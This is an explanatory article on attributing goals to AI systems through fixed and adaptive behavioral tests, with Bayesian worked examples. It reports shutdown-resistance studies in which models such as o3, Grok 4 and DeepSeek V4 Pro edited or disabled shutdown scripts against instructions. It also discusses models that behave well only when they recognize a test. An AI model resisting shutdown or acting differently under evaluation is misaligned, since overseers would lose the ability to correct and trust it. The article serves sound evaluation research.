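# Adaptive and fixed behavioral tests for attributing goals to AI systems

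## What it means to attribute a goal from test behavior

Goal attribution means inferring from a system's behavior what it is trying to bring about. People do this with one another and with animals, and AI safety researchers do it with language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers train these systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behavior, so nobody can look up the goal in the code. Some researchers search for traces of goals in a model's internal states. More often, researchers put the system in a test situation, record what it does, and ask which candidate goal best predicts the result. They can fix the situations in advance and give every system the same ones, or choose each situation based on what the system has done so far.

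Different goals often lead to the same action. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Someone who sees only the discount cannot tell them apart. The distinction may matter more with AI systems. An agent might delete important files because it is working against its users or, as UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) points out, because its instructions conflicted or it misunderstood the situation. In *Model Incrimination*, a paper at a 2026 machine learning conference, researchers built six environments in which models do worrying things, solely for practice in telling such causes apart.

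### Weighing one goal against another

A *goal hypothesis* is a statement of what the system might be trying to bring about, precise enough to predict its behavior in a test. For example, "The model acts to keep itself running, whatever its instructions" predicts that the model will resist being switched off, whereas "The model is selfish" is too vague to predict a particular response. A *test scenario* is a situation that researchers present to the system to see how it responds. To connect hypotheses to scenarios, researchers need a *response model*, which gives the probability of each response to each scenario under each goal hypothesis.

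Response models can be very simple. The method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) treats each hypothesis about another agent as a small computer program that predicts exactly one action at every step. The predicted action gets probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error, and the other available actions share ε equally. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model instead estimates how likely each action would be if each hypothesis were true, which yields a table of probabilities. Either way, the next step is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. For two hypotheses it reads:

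posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the recorded responses are under one goal hypothesis than under the other. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds between the two hypotheses.

### The shutdown-resistance case

In mid-2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, published an experiment showing how much depends on the choice of scenario. The researchers had language models solve a series of easy math problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would shut down the computer it was running on. It could allow the shutdown, or it could edit or disable the shutdown script and finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down",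 three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

The result is alarming if the models were trying to preserve themselves. Gerson and Aditya's *How to design environments for understanding model motives* gives two other possible explanations, that the instructions were ambiguous or that training had taught the models to complete tasks at all costs.

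Two hypotheses could explain the sabotage. Under the survival hypothesis, the model acts to stay running whatever its instructions. Under the task hypothesis, it tries to finish the work the user assigned but allows shutdown if the user has clearly given it priority over the work. In Palisade's original scenario, nobody had specified which took priority, so both hypotheses predict that the model will tamper with the shutdown script. The likelihood ratio is 1, so 79 sabotages in 100 runs favor neither hypothesis.

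Now suppose the user says beforehand that shutdown takes priority over the math. The survival hypothesis still predicts tampering, but the task hypothesis predicts compliance. Say the model has four possible responses (comply, tamper, submit its answers early, look around the file system) and ε is 0.1. Under each hypothesis, the predicted response then has probability 0.9 and each of the others about 0.033. If the model complies, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.033, or 27 to 1 for the task hypothesis. Even prior odds should become 27 to 1, and prior odds of 9 to 1 for survival should become 3 to 1 against it. The ratio depends on the response model, and with ε at 0.3 the same response gives a ratio of only 7 to 1.

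Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran almost exactly this experiment in July 2025, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the model's written reasoning, the team found a conflict between two instructions from the same user, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown. The team then reworded the opening message to make clear that shutdown came first. A further version added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, and a control moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers. Each version ran for 1,000 episodes. A mild preference for staying on, which clear instructions can override, should have its own column alongside the survival and task hypotheses.

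| Scenario | Survival at any price | Mild preference for staying on | Task completion | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown notice, no guidance | resist | resist | resist | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | resist | either | either | 84% |
| Told that shutdown outranks the task | resist | comply | comply | 100% |
| The same, and told it will be wiped | resist | comply | comply | 100% |
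| Asked to shut down after finishing | resist | comply | comply | 100% |

The bottom three rows are strong evidence against a drive that overrides instructions. They don't separate a mild preference for survival from plain task completion, since the two predict the same response in every row. The DeepMind team likewise concluded that the environment was too noisy to measure such a preference, and that the results shouldn't change anyone's mind much about self-preservation. More episodes would not help, because a likelihood ratio of 1 multiplied by itself a thousand times is still 1. Where the ratio is 27, a thousand repetitions give an absurdly large number, because the arithmetic treats the response model as exactly right and every episode as independent evidence about the goal. Repetition gives a precise estimate of how often a model does something in one scenario, but much less information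 about why.

The 84% also depends on what was counted. Palisade had found Gemini 2.5 Pro fully compliant under a similar instruction, but it counted only successful sabotage as non-compliance. The DeepMind team counted any action other than immediately making the request that triggered the shutdown, so a model that read the script first and then made the request was non-compliant. Because groups choose what to record, two of them can run nearly the same test and report different rates.

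Gemini may also have tampered with the script because it thought the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, a hypothesis the scenario was not built to test. Its reasoning raised this possibility in a third of the non-compliant episodes without advance warning, and in 89% of the smaller number with a warning. A model that takes the notice for a trick to get around will tamper with the script even if it places no value on its own survival.

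The case may still be worrying even if all of these results are correct. AI safety researchers have long argued that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, a claim they call instrumental convergence. A model that tampers with the script to finish its math is reasoning this way, and an instruction that stops it once may leave that reasoning in place. But this is a different hypothesis from the model valuing survival as an end in itself, and the two predict different behavior. If the model wants to stay on only to finish the task, its resistance should stop once the task is done, as it did in the control.

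Palisade's later study is much larger. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, goes through the figures model by model. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Such an instruction in the user's message brought GPT-5 down to 0% and o3 to 2%, but Grok 4 only to 72%. Spelling out that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Only the statement that shutdown outranked literally any other instruction got it down to 2%. (Models obeyed less often when the instruction sat in the system prompt, the developer's standing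 instructions, which may account for the 97%.)

The results for GPT-5 and o3 are roughly what unclear priorities would predict. Grok 4 is harder to explain. Ambiguity alone does not explain its 67% resistance rate after the researchers had removed most of the ambiguity, and a drive that overrides every instruction does not explain its 2% rate under the strongest wording. A heavy weight on either finishing the task or staying switched on would fit, if only the strongest wording could override it. The DeepMind control, in which shutdown comes after the work is done, could separate those two explanations, but the DeepMind team ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, not on Grok 4. Thorstad adds that the whole study rests on a single task in which nothing harmful happens, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

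A low rate is also hard to interpret. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) imagine a newly trained model that interferes with shutdown far less than its predecessors. It may care less about its own survival, or it may have become less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. These explanations predict different behavior when the threat does not look like a shutdown procedure. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing cases where interfering would change the outcome with cases where it would not, and they vary this feature independently of many others in a factorial experiment.

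In November 2026, the Beijing firm Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant tests without added guardrails, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). This rate in scripted tests does not by itself identify a goal, and neither did o3's 79 in 100.

### Fixed suites, adaptive testing and two things that resemble it

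If running more episodes of the wrong scenario adds no useful evidence, the choice of scenarios matters at least as much as their number. A *fixed suite* is a set of scenarios that researchers choose before seeing any response and give unchanged to every system. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses a fixed suite of seven workplace computer tasks. Each task had an official route and a tempting shortcut, which company policy forbade in most versions. Two of the tasks had shutdown controls that the agent could subvert. The researchers wrote eight variants of each task and ran ten models three times on each of the 56 variants, for 1,680 runs.

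Models took the shortcut in 86 of those runs, about 5%. Because the variants came in matched pairs, the suite provides some evidence about causes. Blocking the official route raised the count from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs. Among the variants where policy allowed the shortcut, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower when the shortcut did not help with the task, so usefulness evidently affects whether models take it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the benchmark records what models do, not their latent goals.

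In *adaptive testing*, by contrast, researchers (or a program acting for them) choose each new scenario based on the responses so far. The *selection rule* is the procedure for making that choice. For example, a program can follow the rule "Use the scenario for which the remaining hypotheses' predictions differ most." A researcher's hunch from reading transcripts is also a selection rule, but nobody else could repeat it.

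Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of how such a rule might work. Once the model has complied with a clear priority instruction, testing further rewordings of it is a waste of effort, because the two remaining hypotheses, a mild preference for staying on and a goal of completing the task, predict the same response to all of them. A better next scenario would offer two equally good ways to finish the task, only one of which leaves the model running, with no instruction favoring either. A model with a mild preference for staying on should lean toward the option that leaves it running, while a model that only aims to complete the task should show no lean.

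Two other practices are also called "adaptive", and they raise different problems. One is steering a conversation turn by turn. Many current tests use language models in place of a human tester. The *auditor model* writes and steers the scenario, the *target model* is the system under test, and the *judge model* scores the transcript afterwards. The auditor reacts to each reply, and in Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, it can also roll the conversation back and try another line. Even if researchers give the auditor the same fixed suite of starting instructions for every target, the conversations can differ from one target to the next, so each target's test consists of the whole transcript, not only the starting instruction.

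The other practice is rewriting scenarios between runs. The DeepMind team noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped calling any command, apparently taking that to be the way to accept shutdown, so it changed the message to tell the model to keep requesting the next task. The team then tried the finished wording on o3 and o4-mini, partly to check that it had not just tuned the text to one model, and saw no resistance there either. Järviniemi and colleagues, whose first scenarios typically produced no misbehavior, modified them until some appeared. Gerson and Aditya, who have built more than 20 such environments, recommend reworking a scenario or trying other models if no model shows the behavior of interest.

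Rewriting is easy to miss because the published scenarios look like a fixed suite. Every model in the final run may have received identical text, but researchers revised that text in response to earlier model responses, and they seldom report the drafts they abandoned. Here the selection rule is the researchers' judgment about when to stop editing.

### Whether there is a goal to find

Some philosophers doubt that any amount of testing could settle what a system's goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It mainly criticizes a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), under which a decision is directed toward a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming the system is optimizing that function. By this definition,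 a mouse that heads steadily for the cheese in a maze is directed toward cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a mouse that is looking for cheese where there is none. Every path is equally good, so the mouse behaves like one wandering at random. They regard puzzles like this as technical and fixable. The deeper problem is what they call granularity. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not want cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. Anyone can add another condition to the description of a goal, and the observer decides where to stop. They conclude that a good score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it models.

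Much of this is right, as the arithmetic of likelihood ratios shows. A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses someone has listed, so it can favor the better of two poor descriptions and can't identify a goal that nobody thought to list. But a description can fail to fit the behavior. "This cheese" and "any cheese" make different predictions once someone swaps the cheese, although they make the same prediction in a maze without cheese, where the likelihood ratio is 1. A goal attribution that predicts behavior in a new scenario can turn out to be wrong, whether or not goals are real.

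*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key, as expected whether it wants to reach the square or wants keys. When the researchers removed the door, the model still reached the square in about 99% of trials but picked up the useless key in only 17%, which is evidence against the hypothesis that it wants keys. The simple hypothesis that it wants the square doesn't fully explain its behavior either, because 75% of the moves that strayed from the best route went toward the key. And when two equally short routes were available, one of them with a key on it, the model picked up the key in about two thirds of trials.

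Arghal and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Amin and Singh (2016) that an observer who is free to design the environments can identify an agent's goal, provided the agent sees its whole situation, maximizes utility optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, but they do not expect language-model agents to meet those conditions. They also raise the possibility that a system with a bad goal might behave well in a test because good behavior serves the goal. In every scenario that it recognizes as a test, such a system is predicted to respond the same way as one that is simply well-behaved.

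## How many tests adaptive choice saves

### An example with sixteen hypotheses

Suppose researchers suspect that an AI agent values staying switched on and want to know how much. They give it tasks worth points and consider sixteen goal hypotheses, each with a different whole-number limit, from 0 to 15, on the points it would give up to stay on. In each test, the agent can stay on only by giving up a certain number of points. An agent with a limit of 10 gives up any number up to 10 and refuses to give up more. Assume for now that the agent always follows its limit.

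An adaptive tester can start in the middle, with a price of 8. If the agent pays, its limit is between 8 and 15, and if it refuses, between 0 and 7. Each later test halves the remaining range. For example, an agent with a limit of 10 pays 8, refuses 12, pays 10 and refuses 11. Four tests are enough to find any limit from 0 to 15. No plan of yes-or-no tests can guarantee fewer, because three tests have only eight possible sets of answers, and there are 16 possible limits.

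A fixed suite needs 15 tests, one at every price from 1 to 15. Agents with limits of 10 and 11 respond identically to every price except 11, so a suite without that price can't distinguish them. Every other pair of neighboring limits also differs at only one price. The difference between adaptive and fixed testing grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. For 1,024 hypotheses, an adaptive tester needs 10 tests and a fixed suite needs 1,023.

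Four fixed tests would be enough if researchers could write any test they liked. They could express each limit as a four-digit binary number, so that 10 becomes 1010, and have each test reveal one digit. But revealing the last digit would take a scenario in which agents with odd limits give up the points and agents with even limits refuse. No number of points does that, because an agent willing to give up 10 points is also willing to give up 9. Adaptive choice therefore saves tests because the available scenarios can only separate high limits from low ones. A better scenario can save more tests than a better order. One test would be enough if the agent could state its limit and researchers could trust the answer.

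The saving also depends on what researchers want to know. If the question is only whether the agent would give up 8 points, they need one test, which they can choose in advance. Four fixed tests, set at 3, 6, 9 and 12 points, narrow the agent's limit to three or four neighboring values, which may be close enough. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2010) gives an extreme case in which identifying the exact hypothesis takes about as many tests as there are hypotheses, but one test is enough for the tester's actual goal.

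Real agents make mistakes. If the agent gives the wrong response 10% of the time, independently in each run, the four-test search succeeds only when all four responses are right, which happens 66% of the time. Running each chosen price three times and taking the majority raises this to 89%, but takes 12 tests. The fixed suite does worse than this repeated search, even with 15 tests. For any limit from 1 to 14, it is right at most 81% of the time, because a wrong response at either of the two prices next to the limit is enough to shift the estimate.

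### The adaptivity gap

The *adaptivity gap* is the number of tests the best fixed plan needs divided by the number the best adaptive plan needs to reach the same result. In the example it is 15/4, or 3.75.

Guillory and Bilmes use the same kind of threshold problem to prove that, with *n* hypotheses, the gap can grow at least in proportion to *n* / ln *n*. (They count 16 fixed tests for 16 hypotheses because their set includes one test that every hypothesis passes.) Their result is for the worst case, in which the true hypothesis is the one that takes longest to find. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, reach the same growth rate for the average case, with all thresholds equally likely. To pin down a threshold, a plan has to test right next to it. After running a quarter of all the tests, a fixed plan has at most an even chance of having done this, so it needs at least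 an eighth of the tests on average. Halving needs only about log *n* tests.

An adaptive tester can get most of this saving without finding the best possible plan. A simple rule is to pick the test that rules out the most hypotheses for its cost. Guillory and Bilmes cite a proof that, with *n* hypotheses and no noise, this rule never costs more than ln *n* times as much as any other strategy. For sixteen hypotheses, that is a factor of 2.8. In the price example, the rule reproduces the halving search.

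For other problems the gap is small. Suppose an auditor has two runs left to trigger as many bad behaviors on a list as possible. Two scenarios each have a 50% chance of triggering behavior X, and a third has a 25% chance of triggering behavior Y. A fixed pair of scenarios triggers at most 0.75 behaviors on average. An adaptive auditor tries for X first, then tries for Y if that worked or X again if it didn't. This raises the average to 0.875, only because the auditor never uses the second run on a behavior already triggered.

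Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, compare adaptive and fixed plans with the same budget on a broad class of such coverage problems. They prove that the best adaptive plan achieves at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times as much as the best fixed plan, so the best fixed plan always achieves at least 63% of the adaptive result. The proof requires the outcomes of different tests to be independent, each extra success to add less than the one before, and no success to reduce the total. If a success can reduce the total, the gap has no limit. The guarantee also depends on the budget being fixed. Golovin and Krause point to earlier work on covering everything at the lowest cost, where the gap can grow in proportion to the number of available items.

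Goal attribution usually resembles the threshold problem more than the coverage problem. If an agent refuses at a price of 8, researchers can predict how it would respond at 12, because the same goal lies behind both responses. In the coverage problem, failing to trigger one behavior gives no information about another. So adaptive choice helps auditors less in collecting examples of misbehavior than in explaining them.

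### Two goals, three goals

Even in goal attribution, adaptive choice sometimes has no long-run advantage. In *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012) consider a tester who must run a fixed number of tests and then name the true hypothesis. They prove that with two hypotheses, the best adaptive plan lowers the probability of error no faster, as the number of tests grows, than repeating the single best test.

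The probability of error falls faster when the two hypotheses' predictions are further apart. If an agent resists shutdown with probability 0.9 under one goal and 0.1 under the other, each further run multiplies the probability of error by roughly √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, where each term is the square root of the product of one response's probabilities under the two goals. When the two sets of probabilities are not mirror images, the formula replaces the square roots with whichever other powers give the smallest sum. Earlier responses change the odds between the two goals but not which test separates them best. Adaptive choice may still help a little over a handful of runs, since the theorem concerns only the long-run rate.

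With three goals the tester has three pairs to separate, and the earlier responses show which pairs still matter. The example that Nitinawarat and colleagues give involves three sensors, one of which is near an event. In terms of goals A, B and C, and with a 10% chance of an untypical response, it looks like this:

| Probability that the agent resists | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
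| Scenario a | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Scenario b | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Scenario c | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Scenario a separates A from B and A from C, but not B from C. A fixed plan has to tell every pair apart, so it divides its runs equally among the scenarios, and only two thirds of the runs help separate any given pair. An adaptive tester runs the scenario that belongs to whichever goal is currently in the lead. If that goal is A, every run of scenario a helps separate A from both B and C, and the tester no longer needs to know whether B is likelier than C. If the leading goal is wrong, another goal soon takes the lead as more responses come in.

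Each run multiplies the probability of error by about 0.71 under the best fixed plan and by 0.64 or less under the adaptive plan. Ignoring constant factors, reducing the error to one in a million takes about 41 runs with the fixed plan and about 31 with the adaptive plan. This saving is useful but much smaller than the reduction from 1,023 to 10. Nitinawarat and colleagues also show that no adaptive plan with a fixed number of runs can get the factor below 0.6 in this example, which would mean about 27 runs.

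So far the number of tests has been fixed in advance. Letting it vary often saves more tests than choosing the scenarios adaptively. In the price example, a tester could try the prices in order from 1 upward and stop at the first refusal. If all sixteen limits are equally likely, this takes 8.4 tests on average instead of 15, without choosing scenarios adaptively.

*Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) separates the gain from choosing when to stop testing from the gain from using earlier results to choose each test. It adds the expected number of tests to a penalty for naming the wrong hypothesis, and compares the lowest total that each type of plan can reach. One example has two hypotheses and two noisy measurements. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals a million tests, the leading term of the total is at least 15.5 for a plan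 that fixes both the tests and their number in advance. It falls to 6.1 if the tester chooses measurements without looking at the results but may stop once the evidence is strong enough, and to 4.6 if the tester also uses the results to choose measurements. These totals are rough because they leave out smaller terms, but in this example most of the gain comes from stopping at the right time.

When the number of tests can vary, adaptive choice can save tests even with only two hypotheses. According to Naghshvar and Javidi, this happens exactly when the best test for confirming one hypothesis when it is true differs from the best test for confirming the other. In the shutdown case, for example, an agent whose goal is survival might resist half the time in one scenario, while an agent whose goal is the task resists only 1% of the time. A single act of resistance would then favor the survival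 hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of 50. In a second scenario, the survival agent might comply 1% of the time and the task agent half the time, so a single act of compliance would be equally strong evidence for the task hypothesis.

If the survival hypothesis is true, each run of the first scenario typically multiplies the odds in its favor by about 5, while each run of the second multiplies them by 1.9. A tester who chooses each scenario based on the results so far will mostly use the first and reach odds of a million to one in about 9 runs. Alternating between the two would take about 12 runs.

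The gain from adaptive choice disappears if one test is the most informative whichever hypothesis is true and the others are noisier versions of it. When there is a gain, the tester doesn't need to revise the plan after every response. Naghshvar and Javidi reach the best possible leading term with two phases, one to find the likely hypothesis and another to confirm it. Testing in stages uses the same idea.

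### Inferring an agent's reward by choosing its environment

These theorems assume a short list of hypotheses, but an agent's possible goals may instead form a continuous range. Each goal can then be described by a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world the agent could bring about. Inferring the reward function from behavior is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It generally fails in a single environment, because many reward functions explain the same behavior equally well.

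Arghal and colleagues cite a theoretical result on identifying an agent's goal by designing its environments. The result, from Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), relies on repeated halving. It assumes an agent that always acts optimally and an experimenter who can build any environment from a given set of states. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choices show which state in each pair is better. One environment can include all the pairs, so each round halves the candidates for best state. The same method finds the worst state.

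For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent prefers the gamble, the experimenter worsens the odds, and if not, improves them. The odds at which the agent switches show where that state falls between worst and best. Again, one environment covers all the states in each round. With 100 states, and odds measured to the nearest hundredth, the whole procedure takes about 21 environments. A fixed set of gambles at every hundredth would take 99, even if the experimenter already knew the best and worst states. No number of tests can reveal whether all rewards have been multiplied by a positive number or had the same amount added to them, because neither change affects what the agent does.

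Real experimenters can't build any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also ran a simulation in which the experimenter could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. An adaptive program chose each maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, even if the agent responded in the least informative way. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The adaptive program reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

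Cutting the number of mazes from 25 to 16 is a far smaller saving than the theory allows for an unrestricted experimenter. The true adaptivity gap may be even smaller, because random mazes are not the best possible fixed suite. But the random methods seemed to stop improving, while the adaptive one did not. Amin and Singh suggest that the random methods had by then extracted all the information typical mazes could provide.

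*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses a different selection rule. The program picks the environment where acting on its current best guess about the reward could turn out worst, judged by the other rewards it still considers possible. This avoids using tests on details that would never affect behavior. In one experiment, an expert had to reach any of three goal squares in a maze while avoiding lava, and the program could move the obstacles. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, the program had located all three goals and the strips of lava.

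With one fixed maze, the expert went to the nearest goal every time, so more demonstrations would never have revealed the other two. Random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some had no route to any goal.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then tested the methods on simulated robots and a larger maze, using 50 demonstrations per method. For each method, they trained a new agent on the inferred reward and measured its performance in environments the method had not seen. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 100 means as good as the expert.

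| Task | One fixed environment | Environments chosen at random | Environments chosen adaptively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the improvement came from variety, and adaptive choice added nothing further. In the maze and in Swimmer, adaptive choice did better than random choice by 18 and 16 points. Both differences are less than two standard errors, so the evidence for them is fairly weak. Swimmer is also an odd case, because two methods that copied the expert without inferring any reward scored 110 and 130 there.

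In all of these experiments, the agent tries to do well by its own reward and has no reason to hide what it is pursuing. The experiments are the closest measurements of how many tests adaptive choice saves in identifying a goal, but they don't show how many it would save with a language model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

### Savings on language models

The largest measured savings on language models come from tests of ability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system that adapts standard benchmarks to the model it is testing. ATLAS uses an item response model, which places models and questions on one scale. From the answers of more than 3,000 models, it estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. For a new model, ATLAS starts with a question of medium difficulty,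 updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and draws the next question at random from the five most informative at that level. It asks at least 30 questions and stops once the estimate is precise enough.

ATLAS needed 30 to 89 questions per benchmark. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, it used 41 of 5,600 questions, and its ability estimates differed from those based on the full set by 0.157 on average, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. That is a saving of more than 99%, but a full benchmark contains many more questions than anyone needs to place a model on a scale, so a well-chosen short fixed test is a fairer comparison. On WinoGrande, another benchmark, adaptive choice and the freedom to stop early together let ATLAS match the accuracy of a fixed subset of 133 questions with 70, about half as many.

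Adaptive testing of medical knowledge gave similar results. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 models with a confidential bank of 2,815 exam questions. They already knew each question's difficulty from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. The adaptive test used about 37 questions, or 1.3% of the bank, and its scores correlated at 0.988 with scores from the whole bank. Testing a model took minutes instead of hours. Zheng and colleagues recommend the method for screening and routine monitoring but say it can't replace clinical validation or safety studies.

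Neither result comes from a test of goals. A question on a medical exam has a right answer, and stronger models are more likely to give it, so ability behaves much like the limit in the price example. Some goal hypotheses have this structure too. The wordings that researchers tried on Grok 4, for instance, can be ordered by how strongly they instruct it to allow shutdown. Resistance nearly vanished only with the strongest wording, so an adaptive tester would next try wordings between the two strongest. But many goal hypotheses, such as "wants to finish the task" and "thinks the notice is a puzzle", have no natural order.

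Ability tests also have the advantage that thousands of models have already answered the same questions. Nobody has a comparable set of models with known goals from which to estimate how each goal affects each response. The closest thing is a collection such as AuditBench, which has 56 language models with implanted behaviors. Because the builders know which behavior they put into each model, researchers could count how many scenarios an adaptive auditor and a fixed suite each need to find it. But an implanted behavior may be easier or harder to find than a goal that a model picks up in ordinary training.

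### What the saving costs

An adaptive test takes fewer runs but often more time. Researchers can run all fifteen prices in the fixed test at once, but they have to run the four adaptive ones one after another. If each run takes an hour, the fixed test finishes in one hour and the adaptive test in four. Two batches of three prices would take two hours and six runs. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give this delay as a main reason for studying fixed plans, and add that a tester sometimes has to choose the next action before they can accurately measure the outcome of the last one. Runs on language models are often cheap, and a developer can start hundreds at once, so the delay may matter more than the number of runs.

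The tester also has to predict responses before choosing a test. With 1,000 candidate scenarios and sixteen hypotheses, this requires 16,000 sets of probabilities, and estimating them with a language model may take more computation than the runs it saves. Amin and Singh could not calculate the best maze exactly, so their program compared ten candidates at a time. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for larger tasks, computation grows with the number of candidate environments and with the square of the number of rounds. In ATLAS, most of this work happens before the test begins, when thousands of models answer every question. That much preparation makes sense for a benchmark that many people will reuse, but much less for a new scenario written to investigate one model.

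The most serious drawback of adaptive choice is that it skips tests that look redundant. Suppose the agent's true limit is 10, but it misreads the scenario at a price of 8 and refuses. The adaptive tester concludes that the limit is below 8, tries 4, 6 and 7, sees the agent pay each time, and reports a limit of 7. Four yes-or-no responses can form sixteen records, and each fits exactly one of the sixteen hypotheses, so no set of responses could reveal that the response model is mistaken.

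The fixed suite would reveal an agent that pays every price up to 7, refuses 8, pays 9 and 10, and refuses everything above 10, a pattern that no limit predicts. Fifteen responses can form 32,768 different records, and only sixteen of them fit a hypothesis, so a misreading or a wrong response model can be detected in many ways. Guillory and Bilmes state that their results assume no noise and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Neither assumption is safe for a language model whose goal is in question.

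Repeating the test at a price of 8 would help only if the mistake were random. Golovin and Krause distinguish random mistakes from persistent noise, where the same test gives the same wrong answer every time. A model that misreads a shutdown notice as part of a puzzle may do so on every run, and then only a different scenario can expose the error.

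## When the way tests were chosen can be left out of the analysis

In an adaptive test, the agent's responses help determine which scenarios it meets, so agents with different goals will leave records that differ in scenarios as well as responses. Even so, a likelihood ratio comparing two goals often needs no correction for how the tester chose the scenarios. If the tester picked each scenario using only what was already in the record, the probabilities of those choices cancel, and the ratio depends only on how probable the recorded responses are under each goal. A way of choosing tests with this property is called an *ignorable design*.

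### Why the selection rule cancels

A record is a list of scenarios and responses in order. Its probability under a goal hypothesis is a product with two terms for every test. The selection term is the probability that the tester picks this scenario, given the record so far. The response term is the probability that the agent then responds as it did. With *x* for scenarios, *y* for responses and *g* for the goal:

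P(record | g) = P(x₁) × P(y₁ | x₁, g) × P(x₂ | x₁, y₁) × P(y₂ | x₂, g) × …

The goal appears only in the response terms. The selection terms are the same under every goal, so they cancel when we divide the probability under one goal by the probability under another. This leaves the ratio that a fixed suite of the same scenarios would have given.

The formula relies on two assumptions. First, each response depends only on the current scenario and the quantity under study, not on earlier scenarios or responses. Second, the choice of the next scenario depends on that quantity only through the earlier scenarios and responses. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, call a design "well-behaved" if both hold. They write about clinical trials, where a design that chooses the next patient's dose based on how earlier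 patients responded is well-behaved.

Consider again an agent that may value its own survival or may only want to finish its task. In an ambiguous scenario, where nobody has ranked shutdown against the task, suppose the survival agent resists with probability 0.8 and the task agent with probability 0.6. In a clarified scenario, where the user has put shutdown first, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. The agent resists once in the ambiguous scenario and then complies twice in the clarified one. The tester chose partly by chance, with probabilities that depended on the responses so far:

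| Step | Survival | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Tester starts with the ambiguous scenario | 1 | 1 |
| Agent resists | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| After a resistance, tester picks the clarified scenario | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent complies | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| After a compliance, tester picks it again | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent complies | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0324 | 0.2187 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.0324 / 0.2187, or 0.148, which favors the task hypothesis by 6.75 to 1. If the tester had planned all three tests in advance, every selection term would be 1 and the products would be 0.072 and 0.486, which also give a ratio of 0.148.

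The decision to stop works the same way. Suppose the tester planned to continue until one hypothesis led by at least 5 to 1. The ratio is 1.33 after the first test, 0.44 after the second and 0.148 after the third, which is below 1/5, so the tester stops. The recorded responses determine this decision, so given those responses, it has the same probability under both goals.

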